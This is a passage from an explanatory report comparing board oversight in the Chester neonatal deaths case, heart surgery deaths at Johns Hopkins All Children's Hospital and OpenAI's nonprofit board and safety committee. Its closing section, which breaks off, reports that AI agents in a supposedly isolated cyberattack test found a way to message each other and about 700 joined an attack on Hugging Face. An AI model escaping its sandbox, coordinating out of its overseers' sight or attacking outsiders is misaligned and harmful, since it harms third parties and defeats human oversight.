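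| | Would the planned measures prevent any further problem? (Wilkie) | Brearey: not completely |
| | Could the nurse have access to babies unsupervised? (Fallon) | Chambers: she would be supervised, and competence was the most plausible explanation |
| | For how many of the babies had she been on shift? (Fallon) | Harvey: 10 of the 13 |
| | How will findings reach the board? (Hopwood) | Chambers: through a dashboard and weekly executive meetings |
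| 10 January 2017 | Why did staffing shortages not show up in reports to the board? (Hopwood) | Kelly: there had been no significant issues at the time, and other trusts also missed the standard |
| | Do the consultants accept the recommendations? (Wilkie) | Harvey: two of them had received the draft for comment |
| | Are the complaints about the consultants' behaviour accurate? (Wilkie) | Kelly and Chambers: yes |
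| 13 April 2017 | What if the consultants still want the police after another review? (Hopwood) | Chambers: the executives would discuss it with them |

The July questions were good. Wilkie, who called himself a lay person, asked almost exactly what the inquiry would ask eight years later. But the directors accepted incomplete answers. When they discussed what the police would do, the director of legal services gave his own understanding, and the minutes contain no plan to ask the police.

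The board also needed to ask more about Harvey's figure of 10 out of 13. A nurse who worked 30 per cent of all shifts would, on average, be on duty for about four of 13 deaths. Ten is far more than four, but a highly trained nurse who does overtime will spend more time with the sickest babies, and in a large staff somebody is more likely to stand out by chance. To interpret the figure, the board needed the same count for every other nurse, the number of shifts each had worked, and a list of deaths drawn up by someone who had not seen the rota. The directors learned only that the nurse was full-time and worked overtime.

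The executives could fairly say that the specialists supported their plan, which was to supervise the nurse, continue studying the data and commission an external review. Jayaram told the board that most of the paediatricians thought it proportionate. When Nichol asked for alternatives, Jayaram said the only one was to go straight to the police, who would want hard evidence. He also warned that the review might be inconclusive and only cause delay. The directors could have guarded against this by setting a date for calling the police if the deaths were still unexplained. Instead they agreed to meet again after the review.

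### What the reviews could rule out

The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the doctors' professional body, conducted the external review. Harvey had promised the board that the reviewers would hear the explicit concerns about the nurse. The Chester Chronicle later reported their public findings, which included significant gaps in the medical and nursing rotas. The college also recommended a detailed study of individual cases, and a neonatal specialist, Jane Hawdon, carried one out.

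Private Eye magazine, whose special report questions the murder case, sets out the evidence that made the executives' view reasonable. Hawdon found "significant, suboptimal clinical care" in 14 of the 17 cases she reviewed. Nursing colleagues reportedly thought highly of Letby. According to a report quoted by the magazine, the consultants based their allegation on the rota and a "gut feeling", with no other evidence against her.

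Poor care is a serious finding, but it does not exclude deliberate harm. It is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a specialist who examined 17 deaths and collapses at another hospital might find lapses in many of them too. Thirlwall's main objection was that the internal and external reviews failed to address properly whether someone was harming the babies, according to the summary in *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026) by Bond Turner, solicitors who represented families.

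How much a clean review should reassure a board depends on how likely it was to find the problem. Suppose the directors put the chance of deliberate harm at 20 per cent. A review of staffing and leadership might notice such harm one time in 20, if it existed. If that review finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) = 19%.

An investigation designed to detect deliberate harm might notice it nine times in ten. If that finds nothing, the probability falls to

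(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 2.4%.

These numbers are invented, and both calculations assume no false alarms. But a board that hears only that a review "does not highlight any single individual" cannot tell which of the two kinds of review it has received. Adding more reviews of the first kind does not help much either.

Relations with the consultants got worse during these months. In September 2016 Letby filed a formal grievance about being moved from the unit to a clerical job. That month Jayaram told Chambers in an email that his colleagues did not feel listened to and feared their relationship with management was breaking down. Chambers told the inquiry that the email concerned a dispute over fundraising for a new unit, the BBC reported. The hospital upheld Letby's grievance in December.

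### The meeting of 10 January 2017

The next meeting in these minutes was scheduled to last an hour, according to the paper prepared for it (Countess of Chester Hospital, 2017). No consultants attended. Harvey said the reviews pointed to problems of leadership, escalation and timely treatment. The minutes, *Extra-ordinary Board of Directors (Private)* (Countess of Chester Hospital, 2017), record that Chambers told the directors the link to an individual was unsubstantiated and "not the case". Yet the directors had not received Hawdon's review, and four further case reviews by Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, were unfinished.

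The executives also reported that the unit had had no significant incidents in the six months since the summer. This was consistent with every explanation under discussion, because the hospital had made several changes at about the same time. The unit had stopped taking the sickest babies, it was less busy and better staffed, and Letby no longer worked there.

Hopwood came closest to exposing the weakness in the executives' account. She pointed out that the review blamed staffing shortages, yet neither the quality committee nor the board had seen them in its regular indicators. Either the board's reports had been badly wrong, or staffing was a poor explanation for the babies' deaths. This also puzzled Wilkie. Kelly replied that few hospitals met the standard, which made staffing look even less likely as the reason for the deaths at Chester in particular, but the discussion moved on to recruitment.

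The human resources director then read out a statement from Letby about how the accusation had affected her. Chambers described the consultants' behaviour as bordering on victimisation and said the hospital would seek an apology from them. Fallon called their comments unacceptable, and Hopwood asked for assurance that they would not leak the report. The directors heard a statement from Letby but knew the consultants' case only through executives who were in dispute with them. The directors accepted the review and supported Letby's return to the unit.

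Nichol later told the inquiry that the consultants should have been there, and the BBC quoted him as calling their absence "a big failure on my part". Chambers denied misleading the board. The minutes alone cannot show what Chambers privately believed, but the board's information was one-sided even if he was sincere. When Wilkie wanted to know whether the criticism of the consultants was accurate, he could ask only the people making it.

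### The call to the police

In February 2017 the hospital published a shortened version of the college's report. According to HSJ, a journal for NHS managers, Harvey said that the hospital's reviews had met the college's recommendations, but the consultants disputed this. Letby was due back on the unit at the end of March but did not return. On 28 March the executives met senior consultants and the regional neonatal network to agree what to do next.

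The hospital then hired a criminal barrister, Simon Medland. He attended the board meeting of 13 April and, according to Private Eye, said he could see "no evidence of a crime". The minutes, also titled *Extra-ordinary Board of Directors (Private)* (Countess of Chester Hospital, 2017), record Chambers saying that it might be easiest to phone the police and worrying that the matter could get away from them. Hopwood replied that it already had. The directors still agreed to explore a "forensic review" with Hawdon, and were asking whether it would cover four cases or eight.

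Two weeks later, on 28 April, senior paediatricians met the chair of the local panel that reviews child deaths, with a chief superintendent from Cheshire Police also present. Chambers wrote to the chief constable on 2 May, and the investigation began on 5 May, according to a BBC timeline. The executive who answered HSJ's questions said that the 28 April meeting had led to the meeting with the police. If so, the long argument over whether the police would be interested ended within days after an officer heard from the doctors.

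The police were not immediately convinced. Private Eye quotes notes in which an assistant chief constable said he saw nothing in the reviews about the direct allegation. This supports the executives' claim that they had no obvious proof to hand over. It also shows the problem with waiting for the reviews, which had not properly examined that allegation.

### How sure a board needs to be

Chambers told the inquiry that he had acted in good faith, and said he was "truly sorry" for any pain his decisions had prolonged. In 2016 and 2017 he maintained that the hospital would have called the police if it had really believed the nurse was responsible. He and his colleagues feared destroying an innocent person's career on the evidence of a rota. That fear was legitimate whether or not the later convictions are safe.

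But belief was too high a standard. Let *p* be the probability that a member of staff is harming patients, *H* the harm of failing to act if the suspicion is true, and *C* the harm of acting if it is false. Acting is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

If failing to act would be 20 times as harmful as acting wrongly, the board should act once *p* exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. This supports Thirlwall's statement that protecting patients does not require colleagues to be sure of a suspect's guilt.

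How much evidence a hospital needs before acting against a nurse depends on the action. Moving a nurse to other work is reversible, so a modest suspicion is enough. A police investigation needs more evidence because it could do an innocent nurse much more damage, and dismissal needs more still. The executives moved Letby, partly because the consultants insisted. But they wrongly treated a call to the police as a verdict on her, rather than as a way to get an investigation that the hospital could not carry out itself.

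An early investigation would have been useful whatever the cause of the deaths. If a nurse was harming babies, it might have produced evidence sooner. If she was innocent, she would have had an independent inquiry. Instead, she faced rumour, and managers moved her to an office job and concealed the real reason from her. Chambers admitted in January 2017 that they had not been as honest with her as they could have been. If poor care was to blame, the families would have had a better chance of finding out.

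The consultants had spoken up, unlike the staff whose silence the English surveys in an earlier section tried to measure. But their warning could reach the non-executives only through people who disagreed with it. Nichol could have provided another route by inviting the consultants to every discussion, meeting them without executives present and letting the board commission its own expert. In July, he and the quality committee's chair had undertaken to stay in very close contact with the review, but the medical director was running it.

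### Other maternity inquiries

Inquiries into English maternity services have found similar problems, although they mostly concerned poor care rather than suspected crime. Bill Kirkup, a doctor, reported in 2015 on deaths at Morecambe Bay. The trust had commissioned an outside review of its maternity service while seeking foundation status, but did not give the findings to its two main regulators until April 2011, after it had won that status. In 2022 Donna Ockenden, a midwife, found that some outside reviews of Shrewsbury and Telford had given false reassurance while families kept raising concerns.

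East Kent, which Kirkup also investigated in 2022, is a partial exception. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reviewed the service there and identified serious problems in 2016, but the trust responded too weakly. Commissioned reviews are therefore not always lenient. A board needs to know what the reviewers were asked, read their full findings and have someone other than the executives check how the trust responds.

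In June 2025 the government ordered a national investigation of maternity and neonatal care, led by Valerie Amos, a former minister. In initial reflections that December, she counted 748 recommendations from earlier reports. Thirlwall reviewed three decades of NHS inquiries and found in 2026 that the health service had not implemented most of their recommendations and had no effective way to track them. She called for independent monitoring.

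## Heart surgery at Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital

In 2017 nearly one in ten children who had heart surgery at Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital in St. Petersburg, Florida, died. The usual rate in the state is about 3 per cent. The hospital had its own board and quality committee, and it belonged to Johns Hopkins, a nonprofit system in Baltimore that trains other hospitals in patient safety. *Heartbroken*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation by Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi, made the deaths public in November 2018.

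### Three boards

All Children's opened in 1926 and became a profitable, independent hospital. Its directors wanted a partner that would raise its profile, and in 2011 they effectively gave the hospital to Johns Hopkins. The Daily Beast's *Florida Children's Hospital Says 13 Heart Surgery Patients Were Hurt by Care* reports that the directors handed Johns Hopkins near-complete authority.

The local board continued under the new parent. Federal rules still made it legally responsible for the hospital, and it approved doctors' reappointments. Two boards in Baltimore sat above it, one for the Johns Hopkins Health System and one for Johns Hopkins Medicine. In practice the parent chose the executives, though the local board was answerable for them. By the end of 2012 two doctors from the parent's Baltimore hospitals held key posts, Jonathan Ellen as chief executive and Paul Colombani as chief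 of paediatric surgery. The Baltimore boards oversaw six hospitals and were unlikely to follow one small surgical unit unless someone told them to.

Heart surgery patients made up less than 3 per cent of admissions but usually accounted for 13 to 17 per cent of the hospital's billing. In 2012 Johns Hopkins had announced a plan to double its profit, partly by expanding lucrative specialties of this kind. Ellen told the reporters that safety and quality drove the hospital's decisions, and that he did not know how much money the programme made.

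### The programme's decline

For years James Quintessenza had performed most of the difficult operations, with consistently good results. The new leaders hired another surgeon, Tom Karl, and began dividing cases equally among him, Quintessenza and Jeffrey Jacobs. They also relied less on the private-practice heart and intensive-care doctors who had worked in the unit. Quintessenza left in June 2016 after disagreements with Colombani. At least four children died in the next six months, giving the programme its highest six-month death rate in eight years.

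In early 2017 the hospital started sending babies under a month old to other hospitals because their operations are often the hardest, but its results still got worse. Three babies died within a week around the end of May. That month Ellen had promoted Jacobs to co-director and written to staff about "new heights of innovation". Later in the year Ellen and Karl agreed that Karl would stop operating. Karl and Jacobs declined to comment to the newspaper, and the hospital did not dispute its reporting.

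Neither the hospital nor the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which collects results from almost every American children's heart programme, would release single-year death rates. The Tampa Bay Times' *How we calculated All Children's surgical mortality rates* explains how the reporters calculated the rates themselves from state billing records.

| After heart surgery | All Children's, 2017 | Usual figure in Florida |
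| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 9.6% | about 3% |
| Sepsis | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| Wounds that split open | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Use of a heart-and-lung support machine | 9.6% | about 2.3% |
| Median stay after surgery | 14 days | 7 days |

These were the worst results at any Florida programme in ten years on every measure except the support machine. The newspaper's figures imply that the hospital's death rate was about 2.8 per cent in 2015 and 3.0 per cent in 2016.

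The comparison is not adjusted for risk, which matters a great deal in this field. BayCare's *Pediatric Cardiac Surgery Outcomes*, from the owner of a nearby children's hospital in Tampa, lists national death rates from 0.4 per cent for the simplest group of operations to 13.3 per cent for the most dangerous. But harder cases probably don't explain the high death rate at All Children's, because the hospital had begun avoiding complicated cases by March 2017 and only one of the year's eight deaths came in the first quarter. The billing records also included only 83 of the 106 admissions the hospital counted. Even if all 23 missing patients survived, the death rate was 7.5 per cent, far above normal.

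### What eight deaths can prove

At a death rate of 3 per cent, 83 cases would produce about 2.5 deaths (83 × 0.03). Eight or more deaths would occur by chance in about one year in 280, or about one year in 70 using the hospital's count of 106 cases, so by the end of 2017 chance was a poor explanation for the deaths.

At the end of June, chance was still a plausible explanation for the deaths. At least four children had died by then. If half the year's 83 cases had taken place, the expected number of deaths was 1.2, and the probability of four or more was about 4 per cent. If all ten such programmes in Florida were this size, chance alone would give one of them a half-year that bad about three times every four years.

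A smaller decline would be much harder to detect. Suppose a board investigates only when chance alone would produce at least as many deaths less than 5 per cent of the time. With 83 cases a year and a normal death rate of 3 per cent, it would not investigate until there were six deaths in a year. If the true rate doubled to 6 per cent, the programme would reach six deaths in only 38 per cent of years. In most years the board would not investigate, even though two or three more children would die than at the normal rate.

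Combining several years makes the figures more stable but hides recent change. The society's published four-year average for All Children's rose only from 3.41 to 3.55 per cent. If a hospital had three years at 3 per cent and one at 9.6 per cent, with the same number of operations each year, its average would be 4.65 per cent. The rise at All Children's was smaller, perhaps because the hospital operated on fewer children in 2017 or because a poor earlier year dropped out of the average.

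The unit had expertise in such figures. Jacobs chaired the society's group on national databases, and he had told another newspaper in 2016 that big changes in death rates calculated from billing records "merit further investigation".

Some measures give an earlier warning than deaths. Every patient has a length of stay, so if the median doubles across 83 patients, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Unplanned returns to the operating room are also useful, and these were what worried the staff.

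### Warnings that stayed in the hospital

Six current and former employees told the Tampa Bay Times that by 2015 patients of Karl and Jacobs were returning to surgery with unforeseen complications. Late that year, the four physician assistants who worked in the operating room took specific cases to their supervisor and Colombani and said they doubted both surgeons' abilities. In December they met with the surgeons, the department's leaders and the director of human resources. Four other staff members went to a supervisor, human resources or the hospital ombudsman in 2015 or 2016. Both surgeons continued to operate, and all four physician assistants left.

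The annual death rate in 2015 was normal, so anyone who asked these employees for statistical proof would have concluded that they were wrong. They might have been wrong, since staff sometimes object to new colleagues for poor reasons and this team was going through a difficult reorganisation. But they had named particular operations, which a surgeon from another hospital could have reviewed within weeks.

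Elise Riddle, a cardiologist who chaired the programme's quality improvement committee, later testified that even she could not get comprehensive data on its results. She said "essentially all cardiologists were forbidden from looking at our outcomes data". She was testifying at a hearing on whether her new employer could open a rival transplant programme, which is a reason for some caution.

Federal inspectors found a similar lack of information in January 2019. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2019), the hospital kept no doctor-level data on deaths, readmissions or unplanned returns to surgery. Its senior director of patient safety had seen no risk management reports in her 15 months in the job. Each department chose its own measures, investigated its own incidents and reported whatever it considered relevant.

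The trustees had approved every reappointment that the medical staff recommended in the previous 12 months. To keep the right to perform heart surgery, a surgeon needed 100 open operations in two years, regardless of their results. One surgeon had submitted a list of 244 operations at another hospital. The list did not show whether the surgeon had led them, and All Children's had no data on the patients' outcomes. The hospital renewed the surgeon's privileges for two years.

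On paper, this board had much of what the American surveys associate with good hospitals, including a quality committee, a safety plan and a dashboard. The inspectors' list of measures on the December 2018 dashboard includes hand hygiene, falls and flu vaccinations, but not deaths. Ten of those measures were worse than the year before. The staff council reviewed the dashboard, but the space for an action plan in its minutes was blank.

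Kevin Sowers, the president of the Johns Hopkins Health System, told staff that the former executives knew of the problems and "did not elevate it in appropriate ways to the board", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *13 patients harmed by care at Johns Hopkins All Children's, system says*. The inspectors blamed the board as well, for failing to oversee the medical staff and the quality programme. These explanations can both be true, because executives can conceal a bad unit much more easily from directors who do not ask for the number of deaths in each unit.

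### What Baltimore knew

The hospital's parent, Johns Hopkins Medicine, had exceptional expertise in patient safety. Johns Hopkins doctors had invented a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, and infections fell by 66 per cent when intensive care units across Michigan used it. Yet the Tampa Bay Times' *Johns Hopkins wrote the rules on patient safety* reports that, according to a spokeswoman, chief executive Paul Rothman was "unaware that employees had raised safety concerns" at All Children's.

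Someone in Baltimore must have known by April 2018 that the unit was in trouble, because the flagship hospital began lending it a surgeon twice a month. The parent organization apparently learned that its subsidiary needed help but not that the subsidiary's staff had been giving warnings for more than two years.

But a warning that reaches the top can still fail. In October 2014 Stephen Milner, who directed the system's burn centre in Baltimore, wrote to Rothman that children there were in "serious jeopardy". Rothman met him, but the children's unit stayed open. A judge later dismissed Milner's whistleblower lawsuit and doubted his good faith, and the case settled during his appeal. Rothman faced a serious allegation from a doctor in dispute with colleagues, a situation much like the Chester board's. Milner had asked for a review by outside burn surgeons, which would have tested his claims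 whatever his motives.

In December 2018 the health system's board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm Gibson Dunn. Its lawyers interviewed 119 people and reviewed more than 140,000 documents, but they did not assess the medical care. The firm briefed the boards on its detailed observations. Its public memo, *JHACH Investigation Recommendations* (2019), contains only proposed changes, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference.

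| Recommendation | What it suggests about the old system |
| --- | --- |
| The hospital's president should not control the agenda of the board's quality subcommittee | The president could decide what directors discussed |
| Doctors and quality staff should speak to that subcommittee directly | Directors heard mainly from senior managers |
| Different people should serve as president and physician-in-chief | A doctor's complaint could reach the same person by either route |
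| The quality department should see risk management files | The people responsible for safety lacked the records of incidents |
| Human resources should pass complaints to quality staff, and boards should see staff turnover by unit | Managers treated warnings and departures as personnel matters |
| Department heads should report formally to Baltimore as well as to the president | Baltimore had only informal links with them |
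| Reviewers should examine surgeons' results over periods shorter than four years | Old results could hide new ones |

The warnings probably got no further than the hospital's executives and its personnel and risk files. The parent had too few independent ways to get information from either. A second reporting line to Baltimore may help, but each superior may assume the other is watching, as Stafford's many overseers did. According to the memo, the parent had already begun reviewing every death.

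### Which check worked

Staff detected the problem first, in 2015. The hospital's executives are first known to have restricted surgery in early 2017, and they stopped Karl from operating later that year. In November 2017 they brought in reviewers from Texas Children's Hospital, but Ellen would not release their report. In spring 2018 he told the newspaper, "We've already self-policed our way out." The hospital did not stop heart surgery altogether until October 2018, after the visiting surgeon had taken a job in Chicago.

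The journalists' work began when McGrory met the parents of Katelynn Whipple, a baby who went home with a surgical needle in her chest, as McGrory told Ochoa in *Report Reveals Issues At All Children's Prestigious Heart Institute* (2018). The newspaper's first article, published in April 2018, prompted a state inspection. Inspectors cited the hospital for failing to report two such needles but did not fine it at that stage, according to WUSF's *Officials Missed Warning Signs About Hospital* (2018). Federal officials had left the broader review of the hospital to a private organisation that keeps its inspection details secret.

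The parent organization's board and the federal inspectors took their main action only after the full investigation appeared that November. There is no public evidence that the local board or the boards in Baltimore had intervened before then. Surgery had already stopped, although the article in April may have added to the pressure to stop it. The investigation led to new management and oversight, and families learned from it what the hospital had not told them. The reporters used a complaint from a patient's parent, former employees and billing records. The boards could have obtained all of this earlier, along with the medical records that the reporters could not see.

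### Penalties and changes since 2018

Ellen, Jacobs and vice president Jackie Crain resigned in December 2018 (Associated Press, 2018). Jacobs's lawyer said he had been "forced out". Colombani stepped down as head of surgery but stayed on as a doctor. Three more leaders left in January, and Sowers ran the hospital himself for a time.

The federal inspectors declared "immediate jeopardy", their category for a crisis, and threatened to end the hospital's public funding. That funding covered more than 60 per cent of its patients, according to HealthExec's *All Children's gets another extension to meet corrective actions*. The threat was powerful but hard to carry out without hurting those patients. When a second inspection in February still found faults in governance, the government extended its deadlines. The hospital eventually signed a binding agreement, and an outside consultant was to oversee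 improvements for 12 months.

An internal review found that the unit's care had harmed 13 patients between 2015 and 2018. Cardiovascular Business notes that Florida law required the hospital to report such cases within 15 days. Two families whose children were paralysed after surgery settled for $26 million and $12.75 million, and the family of a girl who died after a transplant in 2018 settled for $2.35 million, according to the Tampa Bay Times. State regulators planned some of the largest fines against a Florida hospital in recent memory. A new state law allows expert doctors to visit struggling children's heart programmes and recommend improvements.

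Quintessenza later returned as chief surgeon, and in June 2026 the hospital's website listed children's heart surgery among its services. *Patient Safety and Quality*, the hospital's own account, states that the trustees now regularly receive the unit's results and that other Johns Hopkins hospitals have adopted many of the recommendations.

The public still gets results slowly. The latest figures for another Florida programme, in the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *University of Florida UF Health Shands Children's Hospital*, combine four years of results, from 2022 to 2025. The hospital had 13 deaths in 824 operations, 0.63 times the expected number of deaths (95 per cent interval 0.33 to 0.96). Even with about ten times as many cases as the newspaper found at All Children's in 2017, the programme could be much safer than average or only slightly safer.

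## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board, which has power over the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days. More recently, a committee of the board has twice asked for a delay to a new model, apparently without resistance. The public knows very little about the delays, far less than it knows about the dismissal.

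### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It needed far more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. In *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an article in The Conversation, the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim writes that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. In return, Microsoft got a capped share of future profits but no seat on the nonprofit's board.

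OpenAI's rules from 2019 let only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold a financial stake in the subsidiary. Directors with a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

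OpenAI's nonprofit board chose its own members. On paper, it had more control than most company boards because no shareholder could vote a director out. Apart from the directors, only the courts and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have intervened.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman worked for OpenAI, as did its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples.

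In a 2024 podcast, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The board that replaced hers responded by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's directors, like Allegheny's, judged their chief executive by information he controlled.

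### Why the dismissal lasted five days

Altman's dismissal was reversed without anyone having to show that it was unlawful. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to much of its technology. Staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself, and it is hard to say how much each motive mattered.

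The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it could not stop employees from leaving. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable models and hardly anyone to run them. Doctors' threats to leave Allegheny helped to alert a board that had been too slow, while a similar threat at OpenAI overturned a decision the board had made. Such a threat shows how strongly staff feel and how easily they can find other work, but it does not show whether the directors were right.

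The reversal still needed the directors' consent, because only they could appoint their successors. On 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. He was joined by Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and a new chair, Bret Taylor, who had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and chair of Twitter, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

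A hospital board is less exposed to this kind of pressure. If surgeons resign, the hospital keeps its building and licence, and a rival could seldom hire the entire staff in a week. The episode probably made it harder for OpenAI's board to threaten another dismissal. A smaller power, such as delaying a release, could be easier to use, since few employees would resign over a three-week delay.

### The agreements of October 2025

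In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, which would become debt unless the company turned into a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on profits. OpenAI's first plan for this change would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

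California set out its terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that his office had spent a year and a half on the investigation. Few charities get that much attention from the small state offices that supervise them.

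Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. Three of them matter most for safety.

- The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The word "sole" applies only to appointments, so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director, but they could not choose the replacement.
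- On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, as they would in an ordinary business decision.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and security in both the development and the release of models. It has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions in this area and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.

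The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the PBC but may observe its board meetings. The Foundation also has a right to certain information from the PBC, including access to its models, staff and research.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, before the agreements, with Altman as a member, and made it independent of management that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

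The mission-only rule helps, but it probably constrains directors less than it seems to. It stops them from releasing a model early because shareholders want the revenue. They could still release it early because delay would let a less careful rival get ahead or keep a useful medical tool from patients, since both are arguments about the mission. A director under commercial pressure may find such arguments unusually persuasive.

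Critics doubted that the new powers would change much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure tends to support his view. OpenAI's *Our structure*, by contrast, states that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first proposal.

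Ebrahim also noticed that the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return had changed. The 2023 return described AI that "safely benefits humanity", without a need to make money. The 2024 return left out "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces the longer history. The wording of a charity's purpose matters because its directors owe that purpose a duty of obedience. The 2025 agreements partly make up for the omission by creating separate duties on safety and security. The omission would matter most where people disagree about whether a decision concerns safety.

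### What the Foundation owns and what its directors own

The restructuring gave the Foundation 26 per cent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's share fell to

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 22.3%.

Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI was still trying to fill a later funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. At that valuation, the Foundation's stake would be worth roughly $275 billion.

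The non-distribution constraint prevents the Foundation's directors from pocketing any of this, but the stake still gives the Foundation a reason to want a high share price. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $2.75 billion on paper, which is more than two years of giving at the $1 billion minimum it promised for 2026. A director with no money at stake could sincerely regret that loss on behalf of the people the grants would help. The mission-only rule bars the PBC's directors from considering shareholders' returns, including the Foundation's, but they could easily describe money for medical research as part of the mission.

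Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of OpenAI, adds figures from court documents. The table combines both sources.

| Foundation director | On the PBC board? | Reported outside interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
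| Sam Altman | Yes | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer; holds shares in Cerebras, a supplier |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
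| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None in Not For Private Gain's count |
| Zico Kolter | No | None in Not For Private Gain's count |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after the count |

If all six counted as not independent, they would make up 55 per cent of the current 11-member board. The share of such directors was 19 per cent among the large nonprofit hospital systems that Lewellen and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because Not For Private Gain includes ties that a stricter test might ignore. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, and the agreements let the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

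The ties also differ in strength. A bank that buys software from OpenAI gains little if one model comes out a month early, but a security failure could hurt it badly. Helion, a fusion power company, has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI, so its investors have a more direct interest in OpenAI's growth.

These are stakes in other companies. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI itself. The 2019 rules limited directors' ownership of OpenAI shares, but Not For Private Gain's list does not cover whether the other directors own any. Any such holdings should become public if OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, as it plans, because an American prospectus must state how much of the company each director owns.

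### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's trial testimony in May 2026. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said that nobody had pushed back.

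The SSC has at least sometimes refused to approve a model until it had better data, which is more than the trustees of All Children's could show when they approved doctors' reappointments. The requests for information may be the more important part of Kolter's testimony, because they suggest that members read what they receive and notice gaps.

But he did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear how many models the committee reviewed. The delays could predate the restructuring, since OpenAI had said in September 2024 that the committee could hold back a release. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much to them. A delay that let a rival launch first would better test whether they do respect it.

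### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on their own, found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined a weekend attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

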